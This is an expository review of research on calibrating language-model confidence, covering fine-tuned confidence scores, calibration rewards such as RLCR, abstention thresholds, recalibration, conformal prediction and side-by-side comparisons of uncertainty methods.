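*Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) argues that prompting alone does not give good calibration. A language model learns to imitate human writing, and most people are poorly calibrated on unfamiliar subjects, so even a model that imitated them perfectly would be poorly calibrated too.

To test this, they removed the options from MMLU questions, so models had to write their own answers, and had a stronger language model grade the results. They tried P(True) and stated confidence on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models. More accurate models had slightly higher AUROCs but were no better calibrated. The best AUROC from prompting was still far below that of Llama 2 7B, the weakest model the researchers had fine-tuned to judge answers.

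Kapoor and colleagues compared three kinds of training. The simplest was a probe, here a small neural network on the model's last layer. The second added a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which lets training change the hidden states. The third kept the adapter but replaced the probe with a prompt asking whether the answer was correct, and trained the model's probability of replying "yes".

The training used about 20,000 graded answers from 16 datasets, plus a penalty that kept the model's predictions close to the original ones. The penalty cut the average expected calibration error (ECE) over six models from 0.30 to 0.11, while AUROC rose only from 70.2% to 71.6%.

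On multiple-choice questions, the probe was enough to beat the untrained methods. Good results on open questions required the adapter and the prompt together. Without training, prompting the model to state its confidence ranked open answers about as well as the weaker trained methods, but the stated confidence stayed poorly calibrated even after temperature scaling. Sampling ten answers and grouping them by meaning could give good calibration but ranked answers poorly.

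Training on about 1,000 graded answers was enough to beat the untrained methods and worked almost as well as training on 20,000, with diminishing returns after about 5,000. The trained scores also worked on unfamiliar subjects. They were about as good on social science as on other subjects, even though the training data contained almost none of it. The adapter with a prompt transferred well between multiple-choice and open questions, but a probe trained on multiple-choice questions did not transfer well to open ones.

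A score could do well across subjects just by tracking which kinds of question are often answered incorrectly. To test this, the researchers replaced the answers in the training data with incorrect options but kept the original right-or-wrong labels, so that only the questions could predict the labels. This score did about as well as a probe but much worse than a score trained on the real answers. Question difficulty therefore explains part of the score's performance, and the rest depends on the answer itself.

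The score also did not depend on a model's special knowledge of itself, since Mistral 7B predicted Llama 2 7B's errors better than Llama did. Kadavath and colleagues had found a small advantage for models predicting their own knowledge, but they compared two models of similar ability. If one model can judge another, a developer can fine-tune an open-weight model to score a closed model's answers.

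In one study, 181 people took a multiple-choice exam with help from Mistral 7B, which showed its answer and a confidence score. They agreed more often with confident answers when the score came from the trained adapter, and largely ignored random scores. The scores mainly helped the weakest participants and did less for average accuracy. Kapoor and colleagues call the study preliminary, and their main comparison had only 20 people for each type of score.

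### Does prompting still fall short?

The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier, but small open-weight models still have the same problem. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3 8B, prompted for its confidence without extra training, had an average ECE of 0.34 on eight mathematics benchmarks and 0.47 on eight others. On training questions, Qwen3 8B, Gemma 4 E2B and Olmo 3 7B each output a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of replies, and their confidence was high even when their answers were wrong.

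There is less evidence on the largest models, and it is more favorable to prompting. In the tests described earlier, the probabilities stated by GPT-5 and GPT-6 Sol ranked answers fairly well. But Kapoor and colleagues' claim is about calibration, and developers have published little about the calibration of recent models. The claim is therefore unsettled for the largest models, though it is well supported for small ones.

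### Why grading rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models seldom admit uncertainty partly because of how developers grade them. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average by guessing and none by abstaining, so even a model that knows nothing averages a quarter of a point by guessing on a four-option question. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks that give no credit for uncertainty, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and SWE-bench.

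Reinforcement learning for reasoning commonly uses the same rule, giving a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Human raters add to the problem because they often prefer confident, fluent answers, and reward models trained on their ratings learn to score such answers higher.

Kalai and colleagues want to change how existing benchmarks score answers. They think extra hallucination tests would do little while the benchmarks that dominate leaderboards still reward guessing. If a wrong answer lost $k$ points, guessing would raise the expected score only when the probability $p$ of being correct was above $k/(1+k)$, which is 75% for a penalty of three points. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense propose reporting a calibration score next to each benchmark result, which they note is compatible with the scoring change.

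The incentive to guess does not fully explain overconfidence. Under the usual grading, a model could guess and add that it is only 30% sure without lowering its score. The grading doesn't reward stating this uncertainty, and raters' preferences discourage it.

Ordinary replies contain few warnings. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. Used as a confidence score, hedging had an AUROC of only 56%. Some questions didn't specify what they referred to, so the model had to make an assumption to answer. Only 27 of 471 such answers stated the assumption or mentioned the missing context.

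### Teaching a model to state its accuracy

Early work on training models to state confidence used supervised examples. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on arithmetic. They divided addition and subtraction problems into narrow types, had GPT-3 answer 100 questions of each type, and used its accuracy on that type as the confidence it should state. If GPT-3 got 19% of one type right, every answer of that type was labeled 19%, whether or not it was correct. The labels are crude because an easy question of a hard type gets too low a number.

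They then tested the model on different problems. On questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, the Brier score was 0.22 for stated confidence, 0.37 for the answer's token probability and 0.34 for a constant. On multiplication and division, stated confidence scored 0.16, which was no better than a constant and worse than token probability at 0.10. Another comparison in the same paper gives 0.29 and 0.13 respectively for what appears to be the same method, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

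Lin, Hilton and Evans found that fifty worked examples in the prompt did almost as well as fine-tuning on thousands, although they calculated the confidence score from the probabilities of five candidate numbers instead of using the number GPT-3 would have stated. GPT-3 therefore probably already had much of the relevant information and learned from training how to express it. They considered reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule more principled, but used supervised training because it was easier to run through OpenAI's interface.

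### Why squared error favors the true probability

Squared error, the basis of the Brier score, is a proper scoring rule, so stating the true probability gives the best expected score. Suppose an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model states $q$. The squared error is $(1-q)^2$ if the answer is right and $q^2$ if it is wrong, so the expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

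The stated number $q$ does not affect $p(1-p)$, and $(q-p)^2$ is zero only when $q = p$. If $p$ is 0.7, the expected squared error is 0.21 for stating 0.7 and 0.30 for stating 1. Absolute error would train the model to exaggerate, because its expected value at $p = 0.7$ is 0.42 for stating 0.7 but only 0.30 for stating 1.

Squared error alone would still be a bad reward, because a model could give an answer it knows is wrong, state 0% confidence and pay no penalty. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore add it to the usual reward for a right answer. With $y = 1$ for a right answer and $y = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

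$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

At $q = p$, the expected reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This increases with $p$, so the best policy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true probability.

Log loss is also a proper scoring rule, but it fails here because its penalty has no upper limit. For an answer with $p = 0.5$, the expected reward would be $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn zero, so the model would get a higher reward by giving a wrong answer.

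### Reinforcement learning with a calibration reward

Damani and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). They trained the base model Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions and removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often lack information. The table compares RLCR with training on correctness alone. Its last three columns are averages over six datasets not used for training.

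| Training and source of the score | HotpotQA accuracy (%) | HotpotQA AUROC (%) | HotpotQA ECE | New data accuracy (%) | New data AUROC (%) | New data ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated confidence | 39.7 | 54 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward, stated confidence | 63.0 | 50 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, average token probability | 63.0 | 72 | 0.36 | 53.9 | 60 | 0.42 |
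| Correctness reward, linear probe | 63.0 | 55 | 0.10 | 53.9 | 53 | 0.38 |
| Correctness reward, second model as classifier | 63.0 | 66 | 0.07 | 53.9 | 58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR, stated confidence | 62.1 | 69 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 68 | 0.21 |

RLCR reduced ECE to nearly zero on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy, and it beat the classifier, which needed a second large model. On new datasets its ECE was much higher, at 0.21, but still the lowest in the comparison.

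The average probability of the answer's tokens ranked HotpotQA answers best, without any training for confidence. Damani and colleagues judge this score poor because it is very overconfident, but RLCR did not improve on it for ranking answers to familiar questions. RLCR did improve calibration and the ranking of answers on new datasets.

In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) train a model with a reward of $2q - q^2$ for a right answer and $-q^2$ for a wrong one, where $q$ is the stated confidence. This is the RLCR reward with the square expanded. On factual questions, training reduced ECE from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. The Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166. Always stating a confidence equal to the new accuracy would have scored 0.23, so the model learned more than to lower its confidence on every answer. The share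 of errors with a stated confidence above 0.7 fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

Guo, Gu and colleagues also trained a model to write a marker during its reasoning whenever it became unsure. A right answer scored 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer scored −2 without it and 0 with it. Under these rewards, using the marker gives a higher expected score when the chance of being right is below about 57%. After training, 59% of wrong answers included the marker, up from 38%, and average accuracy over six datasets rose from 18% to 29%.

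### Supervised training without a target number

Lin, Hilton and Evans had to decide which number the model should state for each answer. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, need only know whether the answer was right. They take the probabilities $q_0, \dots, q_{100}$ that the model gives to the tokens "0" to "100" when it is about to state a percentage, and minimize the average squared error over them:

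$$\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i\left(y - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

The expected loss is provably lowest when the model puts all its probability on the percentage closest to its true chance of being right.

Li and colleagues trained three chat models on HotpotQA and tested them on that dataset and four others. Average ECE fell from 0.28 to 0.11 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.44 to 0.19 for Ministral 8B, but only from 0.38 to 0.29 for Qwen2.5 7B. The training also improved how well the models ranked answers when they expressed confidence as "high", "medium" or "low" instead of as a number.

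Another option is to sample many answers during training so that the user does not have to. In *Uncertainty Distillation*, Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025) sampled 100 answers to each question and counted how often each one appeared. They used known correct answers to convert these frequencies into calibrated probabilities, which they sorted into five levels from "very low" to "very high confidence". They then fine-tuned the model to state the level with its answer.

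On MMLU, this training gave Llama 3.2 3B an AUROC of 74.3%, compared with 54.8% for direct prompting and 64.6% for grouping 20 sampled answers by meaning. For Ministral 8B, the figures were 69.3%, 58.7% and 66.7%. Llama's accuracy on MMLU fell from 61.3% under direct prompting to 53.2% after training, though Hager and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as small. On SocialIQA, a set of questions about social situations, accuracy fell by about 3 points for Llama and 1 for Ministral.

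### Reasoning models that stay overconfident

Calibration rewards work less well when a model begins by stating nearly the same confidence every time. Reinforcement learning can reward only the numbers that the model tries. Wang and colleagues show this by treating each confidence value as an option with logit $\eta_i$ and probability $\pi_i$. If $u_i$ is the expected reward for stating value $i$ and $J$ is the average reward, then

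$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

Training therefore reinforces a value very weakly if the model states it only 1% of the time, even if it is the right one. ConfTuner's loss has a gradient of the same form, which may help explain its smaller effect on Qwen.

When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with RLCR, ECE fell during training but AUROC did not rise. The model's stated confidence mostly moved between a few high values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

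The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised training before reinforcement learning. It samples 50 answers to each question and sets the target confidence for each answer halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the answer's score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a question 60% of the time, right answers get a target of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3, so the average target is still 0.6. CalibSFT then balances the data so that every target value appears equally often. The model learns to state low confidence after wrong answers but learns reasoning only from right ones.

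| Training of Qwen3 8B | Mathematics AUROC (%) | Mathematics ECE | Other tasks AUROC (%) | Other tasks ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 71.9 | 0.34 | 65.7 | 0.47 |
| RLCR | 82.4 | 0.14 | 69.4 | 0.31 |
| CalibSFT | 79.9 | 0.14 | 61.2 | 0.25 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 86.3 | 0.09 | 71.3 | 0.18 |

RLCR improved AUROC on these benchmarks despite the flat curve during training, so it failed only partly. CalibSFT alone improved calibration on the non-mathematical tasks but made the ranking worse there. The combination did best on every measure, though an ECE of 0.18 on unfamiliar tasks is still large.

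Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, directly reward a model for being more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, since good calibration does not guarantee this ranking. They sort a batch of answers by stated confidence and give more weight to the confident ones. With four answers, the weights are 0.25, 0.58, 1.08 and 2.08 from least to most confident. A right answer adds its weight to the reward and a wrong answer subtracts it, so the penalty for a mistake is about eight times as large at the top of the ranking as at the bottom. They report that this beats RLCR at deciding which answers to withhold. But the reward uses only the order of the stated confidences, not their values, so it does nothing to keep them calibrated.

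Training a model to state its confidence shifts the extra computation from the user to whoever trains the model. Hager and colleagues sampled about two million answers for each model and dataset, but the trained model then gives both an answer and its confidence from a single prompt. Users of a closed model usually have to rely on its developer for this training, but they can instead have a trained open-weight model judge the closed model's answers. Li and colleagues report that ConfTuner also improved the calibration of GPT-4o's answers.

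## How does a confidence score become a decision?

A system that gives an answer a confidence of 0.7 can show the answer, withhold it or pass the question to a person. The best choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. In selective prediction, the system answers only when its confidence passes a threshold, which someone has to choose.

### The abstention rule

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $c$ points. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected score for giving it is

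$$p - c(1-p)$$

This is above zero when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

The threshold is 0.50 for $c = 1$, 0.67 for $c = 2$ and 0.90 for $c = 9$. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) traces the rule to Chow (1970).

The rule needs calibrated confidence scores because its threshold is a probability. Suppose $c = 2$, and a model is right on 90% of the answers it gives a confidence of 0.95 but only 60% of those it gives 0.85. The confidence scores rank the two groups correctly, but both exceed the threshold of 0.67, so the system shows all the answers. Each answer in the second group then has an expected score of 0.60 − 0.80 = −0.20.

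A threshold of 0.90 would fix this, but the user needs labelled answers to find it, such as those to the 20 questions that Plaut and colleagues used to set theirs. It would also be wrong if the penalty changed to $c = 1$, because both groups would then be worth showing, and the user would have to choose a new threshold. With a calibrated score, the user only has to put the new penalty into the formula.

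### Risk and coverage

Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. The table shows both for the five answers from the first section, which had confidences of 0.95 (right), 0.90 (right), 0.90 (wrong), 0.80 (right) and 0.60 (wrong).

| Lowest confidence shown | Answers shown | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 20% | 0% |
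| 0.90 | 3 | 60% | 33% |
| 0.80 | 4 | 80% | 25% |
| 0.60 | 5 | 100% | 40% |

Plotting risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve, and a smaller area under it means better selection. Risk does not always fall as the threshold rises. Moving from 0.80 to 0.90 withholds a right answer, which raises the risk from 25% to 33%. A user who can accept a risk of 30% would therefore choose 0.80. Shen (2026) proves in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* that the lowest threshold that keeps risk within the user's limit always gives the most coverage.

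Risk and coverage also determine the average score. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, divide all the points by $1 + c$, so that a right answer earns $1 - t$ and a wrong one loses $t$, where $t$ is the threshold $c/(1+c)$. The average score per question is then

$$\text{coverage} \times (1 - \text{risk} - t)$$

Answering therefore beats abstaining on everything only if the accuracy of the answers shown is above $t$.

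If a score is perfectly calibrated, a threshold of 0.8 keeps the risk at or below 20%. Luo and colleagues point out that the system may still show some wrong answers and withhold some right ones.

### Recalibrating a score

Recalibration uses labelled answers to measure how often a model is right at each confidence level. The simplest method replaces each level with its observed accuracy. If a model assigns 95% confidence to 50 labelled answers and 36 are right, the system treats 95% as 72% from then on. When a right answer earns one point and abstaining earns none, this correction lowers the highest penalty for a wrong answer at which answering is still worthwhile from 19 points to about 2.6.

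Fifty answers leave considerable doubt about the 72%. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.72 \times 0.28}{50}} \approx 0.063$$

which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.60 to 0.84. That is enough to justify answering when an error costs one point, but not when it costs two, because the threshold of 0.67 lies inside the interval. With 500 labelled answers and the same accuracy, the interval would narrow to about 0.68 to 0.76.

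Shen accounts for this sampling error when choosing a threshold. The method uses an exact binomial upper limit on the error rate, which is about 40% at 95% confidence for 14 errors in 50 answers. A threshold qualifies only if this limit, not just the observed error rate, is within the acceptable risk. The limit is stricter when there are several thresholds to choose from.

Shen tested 11 small chat models on two datasets, with 200 labelled questions from each. Only three of the 22 model-dataset combinations had a confidence threshold that met a 20% risk limit, and none had one that met a 10% limit. Those three had actual error rates of 8% to 14% on new questions. Strict limits require many labels, since establishing a risk below 10% with 95% confidence takes 29 answers above the threshold even if all of them are right.

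Many confidence levels appear too rarely for their accuracy to be measured separately, so it is common to fit one curve to all of them. Platt scaling fits a logistic curve to the raw score $s$:

$$\hat{p} = \sigma\big(a \cdot \text{logit}(s) + b\big), \qquad \text{logit}(s) = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, the inverse of the logit, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted to the labelled answers. Temperature scaling of a single score uses the same formula without $b$. Isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down. *Pinocchio* (2026), which applies both to stated confidence, notes that isotonic regression assumes no fixed shape and so can correct errors that a logistic curve cannot.

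The constant $b$ matters most for models that are confident and usually wrong. In Shen's tests, Gemma 3 1B got 25.5% of the ARC-Challenge questions right, with an ECE of 0.687. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE only to 0.262, because no temperature can move a confidence from above 0.5 to below it. Platt scaling, which includes $b$, reduced it to 0.030.

Recalibration usually makes stated confidence much better calibrated. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), isotonic regression lowered its ECE in 19 of 21 model-dataset combinations, in one case from 0.322 to 0.038. It is less clear which recalibration method is best. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) found Platt scaling consistently better than isotonic regression. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), the two performed similarly on P(True) for Llama 3.1 8B across three sets of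 mathematics questions. Isotonic regression cut the ECE by 40% to 83%, and Platt scaling by 39% to 74%.

Terven and colleagues measured how recalibration changes decisions. They computed P(True) for answers from Qwen3 14B and recalibrated the scores with a logistic curve fitted to 500 labelled TriviaQA questions. They also trained a selector, a low-rank adapter, on 8,000 graded answers to predict whether an answer was right. They did no further fitting for NQ-Open, another set of factual questions. The table shows results averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85.

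| Score | TriviaQA AUROC (%) | TriviaQA coverage (%) | TriviaQA risk (%) | TriviaQA average score | NQ-Open average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True), raw | 77.9 | 71.0 | 35.7 | −0.075 | −0.229 |
| P(True), recalibrated | 77.9 | 20.2 | 23.0 | 0.024 | −0.031 |
| Trained selector, recalibrated | 85.2 | 30.9 | 14.5 | 0.042 | −0.012 |

With raw P(True), the system did worse on TriviaQA than if it had abstained on every question. Recalibration left the ranking of answers unchanged but made the average score positive, because the system stopped showing answers whose confidence was inflated.

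A few hundred labelled answers may be enough to recalibrate a model's confidence before applying a threshold. Moon applied a threshold of 0.75, which corresponds to a penalty of three points for a wrong answer, to P(True) from OLMo 3 7B. The average score per question was −0.89 without recalibration, −0.04 with 100 labelled answers, 0.02 with 200 and 0.04 with 2,540.

### What recalibration cannot repair

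Shen proves that recalibrating with a strictly increasing curve leaves the possible pairs of risk and coverage unchanged, because it preserves the ranking of answers. Improving selection therefore requires a score that ranks answers better, such as the one from the trained selector in the table. At a threshold of 0.85, recalibrated P(True) accepted only two of 2,000 TriviaQA answers, while the selector accepted 21% with a risk of 11%.

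Bunched scores cause a similar problem. If a model gives every answer 95% confidence, recalibration changes every score to the same new value, such as 0.72, and the system must still show all the answers or none. Stated confidence is often nearly this uniform. In Shen's tests, the median was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model and dataset, although accuracy ranged from 22% to 92%. Isotonic regression can make the bunching worse because it fits a step function, which gives all the scores on one step the same value. It reduced an average of 20 distinct confidence levels to five, and in the worst cases to one. Shen therefore prefers Platt scaling for choosing thresholds.

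The fitted curve also depends on the questions used to fit it. Moon recalibrated P(True) on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA's more obscure questions. At a threshold of 0.75, the system answered 29% of them and scored worse than if it had always abstained. Recalibrating on PopQA and testing on TriviaQA made the system too cautious. Shen took thresholds that kept the risk within 20% on ARC-Challenge and used them on TruthfulQA, where all five models exceeded that limit by 1 to 31 percentage points. On NQ-Open, even Terven and colleagues' trained selector did worse than always abstaining. A developer whose users start asking different questions therefore needs new labelled answers.

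### Telling the model the threshold

A developer could instead state the threshold in the prompt and let the model decide whether to answer, as Kalai and colleagues propose. Moon tested this on 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that told the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, although a higher threshold should never reduce abstention. The models responded to the offer to abstain but not to the penalty for an error. Even when the prompt stated the probability that an answer was right, the threshold had almost no effect on their decisions.

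A program that applied the threshold to recalibrated P(True) answered 46% of the same questions at 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. It scored clearly better than the models' own decisions at 0.5, but not at 0.75. Larger models may follow a stated threshold better. Moon reports that in a test by Kalai and colleagues, four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, though at 0.75 and 0.9 all four still scored worse than if they had always abstained.

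Training models to follow a threshold has had mixed results. After Moon trained OLMo 3 7B with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, the model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a more lenient threshold it had not seen in training. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents a training method meant to let models adjust to any target the user states, without an external rule.

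### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a score into a set of answers that should contain the right one at a chosen rate. With 99 labelled multiple-choice questions and a target of 90%, the standard method works as follows:

1. For each labelled question, compute an error score, such as one minus the probability the model gave to the right option.
2. Sort the 99 error scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off.
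3. For a new question, compute the same score for every option and keep each option at or below the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.85, the set includes every option with a probability of at least 0.15. When the model gives four options probabilities of 0.83, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.02, the set includes only the first. When it gives them 0.45, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.05, the set includes the first three.

The method assumes that the 99 labelled questions and the new one are exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information. The right answer to the new question is then equally likely to have the smallest error score of the 100, the largest, or any rank in between. Ignoring ties, it falls at or below the cut-off in 90 of the 100 cases, so the set contains the right answer with a probability of 90%. For $n$ labelled questions and an accepted failure rate of $\alpha$, the cut-off is the score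 in position

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the general proof. With fewer than nine labelled questions, a 90% target has no valid cut-off, and the set has to include every option.

The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are not calibrated, but only on average. If easy and hard questions were equally common, a system could reach 90% by including the right answer for 98% of the easy ones and 82% of the hard ones. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs that no useful method can guarantee the target for each individual question without assumptions about the data. The guarantee also depends on the new questions resembling the labelled ones, and *Robust Validation* (2020) notes that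 it fails if the mix of questions changes.

A poor score makes the prediction sets less useful but doesn't break the coverage guarantee. If the error scores were random, each option would have a 90% chance of being kept, so the set for a four-option question would contain 3.6 options on average. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that a set of all possible answers meets any coverage target.

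A developer might show an answer only when the set contains a single option. The 90% guarantee does not apply to those answers, because it holds on average across all the sets, including the large ones. The developer would still have to measure the selective risk of the single answers.

### Removing doubtful claims from free text

An open question has too many possible answers to list, so *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) uses the same idea to shorten a reply. GPT-4 splits its reply into separate claims, each of which gets a confidence score. The system deletes the claims that score below a cut-off and merges the rest into a new reply.

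For each labelled reply, they find the lowest cut-off at and above which the filtered reply contains no false claims. They then sort these values and pick one as the final cut-off, using the same rule as before. For a target of 80%, at least 80% of new replies should contain no false claims after filtering, again on average and for exchangeable data.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested this on 50 GPT-4 replies from each of three datasets and checked the claims by hand. The score that worked best was the number of replies, out of five others sampled, that contained the same claim. For short biographies, the share of replies with no false claims rose from between 25% and 30% to about 80%, while the system kept about half of the claims. For questions people had typed into Google, that share rose by about 15 percentage points after the system removed a quarter of the claims. For mathematics solutions,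 it rose by a similar amount after the system removed about 10%. In one example, GPT-4 listed four people named John Estes, and only the blues musician Sleepy John Estes remained after filtering.

Removing claims cannot add missing information, and an empty reply counts as error-free. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that setting a high target for the share of error-free replies often produced empty or uninformative ones, even when the model had a reference text containing the answer. When they set the cut-off using GPT-4's claims and applied it to claims from smaller models, the share of error-free replies could fall below the target, especially in mathematics.

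Replacing some true claims with plausible false ones also pushed factuality well below the target. Adding enough false claims to the labelled data restored factuality, but many more replies were empty because the scores could not separate true claims from false ones. The score that took the most computation was not always the best. A small entailment model that compared each claim with the reference text did about as well as asking gpt-oss-20b for its confidence, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

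In mathematics, deleting one step can also leave later steps without support, so *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as true.

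## Which methods do best when tested side by side?

In June 2026, Wang and Zhang compared 24 black-box methods on the same models and questions. On open questions, methods that combined stated confidence with several replies did best. A single reply also did fairly well if the prompt asked for probabilities for several candidate answers instead of one number.

The comparison covered four models (Qwen3 4B, Qwen3 30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5 mini) and used 500 questions from each of four datasets. The questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and CoQA were open, and those from TruthfulQA were multiple-choice. By default the models reasoned in writing before answering, and methods that need repeated answers used five per question. GPT-5.1 marked the open answers as right or wrong. Accuracy on the open questions was about 70% under every method, so the comparison mostly reflects the quality of the uncertainty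 scores.

The table shows nine of the methods, averaged over the four models.

| Method | Replies | AUROC (%), all open questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | CoQA | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase from a fixed list | One | 69.8 | 70.7 | 74.8 | 64.0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| One number | One | 72.2 | 73.8 | 76.1 | 66.6 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Distribution over candidates | One | 77.1 | 77.1 | 78.9 | 75.4 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
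| Semantic entropy | Several | 76.1 | 76.8 | 78.2 | 73.3 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Several | 78.3 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 76.3 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| One number, averaged | Several | 80.8 | 82.0 | 84.0 | 76.4 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Distribution, averaged | Several | 82.5 | 84.0 | 84.1 | 79.5 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| DiNCo | Several | 81.7 | 79.8 | 83.4 | 81.7 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| SteerConf | Several | 82.6 | 83.1 | 85.8 | 78.9 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

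Asking the model for a distribution instead of one number raised AUROC by 5 points and cut the expected calibration error (ECE) by 40%, with no extra replies. Wang and Zhang attribute this to the model comparing alternatives and to the "none of the above" option. Calibration improved most on HotpotQA, the hardest of the three datasets, where ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.21.

Averaging the stated probabilities over five replies, which also takes account of whether the replies agree, added another 5 points of AUROC.

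AUROC differences of about one point could easily be due to chance. By a standard formula, an AUROC of 77% measured on 500 answers, 150 of them wrong, has a 95% confidence interval of about ±4 points. Averaging over 12 combinations of model and dataset narrows that to between ±1 and ±2 points. SteerConf and the averaged distribution are therefore tied on AUROC, and semantic entropy and the distribution from a single reply are roughly tied.

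Semantic entropy came tenth of the 11 methods that only compare repeated answers, though all 11 scored between 75.6% and 78.3%. Its low rank is probably due to the small number of samples. Five answers can be grouped in only seven ways (such as 4 and 1, or 3 and 2), so the version of semantic entropy that counts answers has only seven possible values, and many questions get the same score. Methods that use graded similarities, such as the degree score (78.2%), produce fewer ties. In a separate test on Qwen3 4B, the AUROC of sampling methods generally rose with more samples, while that of stated confidence fluctuated.

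More elaborate methods did not do better. In one, five agents with assigned roles propose answers and five others deliberate over them. This method reached 78.7%. Wang and Zhang suspect that agents with a minority answer conform to the majority, which can reinforce a mistake. Another method, which checks whether separate chains of reasoning contain the same steps, reached only 69.8%, probably because two sound derivations of the same answer can differ at many steps.

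Extra replies sometimes made calibration worse. GPT-5 mini answered about 95% of the CoQA questions correctly, and the confidence it stated in a single reply had an ECE of 0.01. Averaging over five replies raised the ECE to 0.11, because any reply that disagrees lowers the confidence in an answer that is usually right. SteerConf raised it to 0.44. Wang and Zhang think GPT-5 mini reacts too strongly to SteerConf's most cautious instruction.

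The calibration figures for semantic entropy and similar methods are less comparable than their AUROCs. These methods don't produce probabilities, so the researchers had to convert their scores to a scale from 0 to 1, and they set aside 50 questions per dataset for this kind of tuning. The ECE therefore depends partly on the conversion.

### The ranking changes with the model

Averages over four models hide a reversal. The table gives each model's AUROC in percent, averaged over the three open datasets.

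| Model | One number | Distribution, one reply | Semantic entropy | Distribution, averaged | SteerConf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 72.8 | 76.5 | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3 30B | 66.5 | 75.0 | 77.9 | 82.9 | 84.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 72.6 | 75.4 | 77.9 | 83.7 | 81.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 76.6 | 81.7 | 71.7 | 80.9 | 79.5 |

Using several replies clearly improved results for the two Qwen models and DeepSeek. For GPT-5 mini, one reply with a probability distribution beat semantic entropy by 10 points and did about as well as the average over five replies. Even a single number beat semantic entropy. The best method for GPT-5 mini, asking for two candidates with probabilities and averaging over five replies, scored 83.1%, only 1.4 points above the single distribution.

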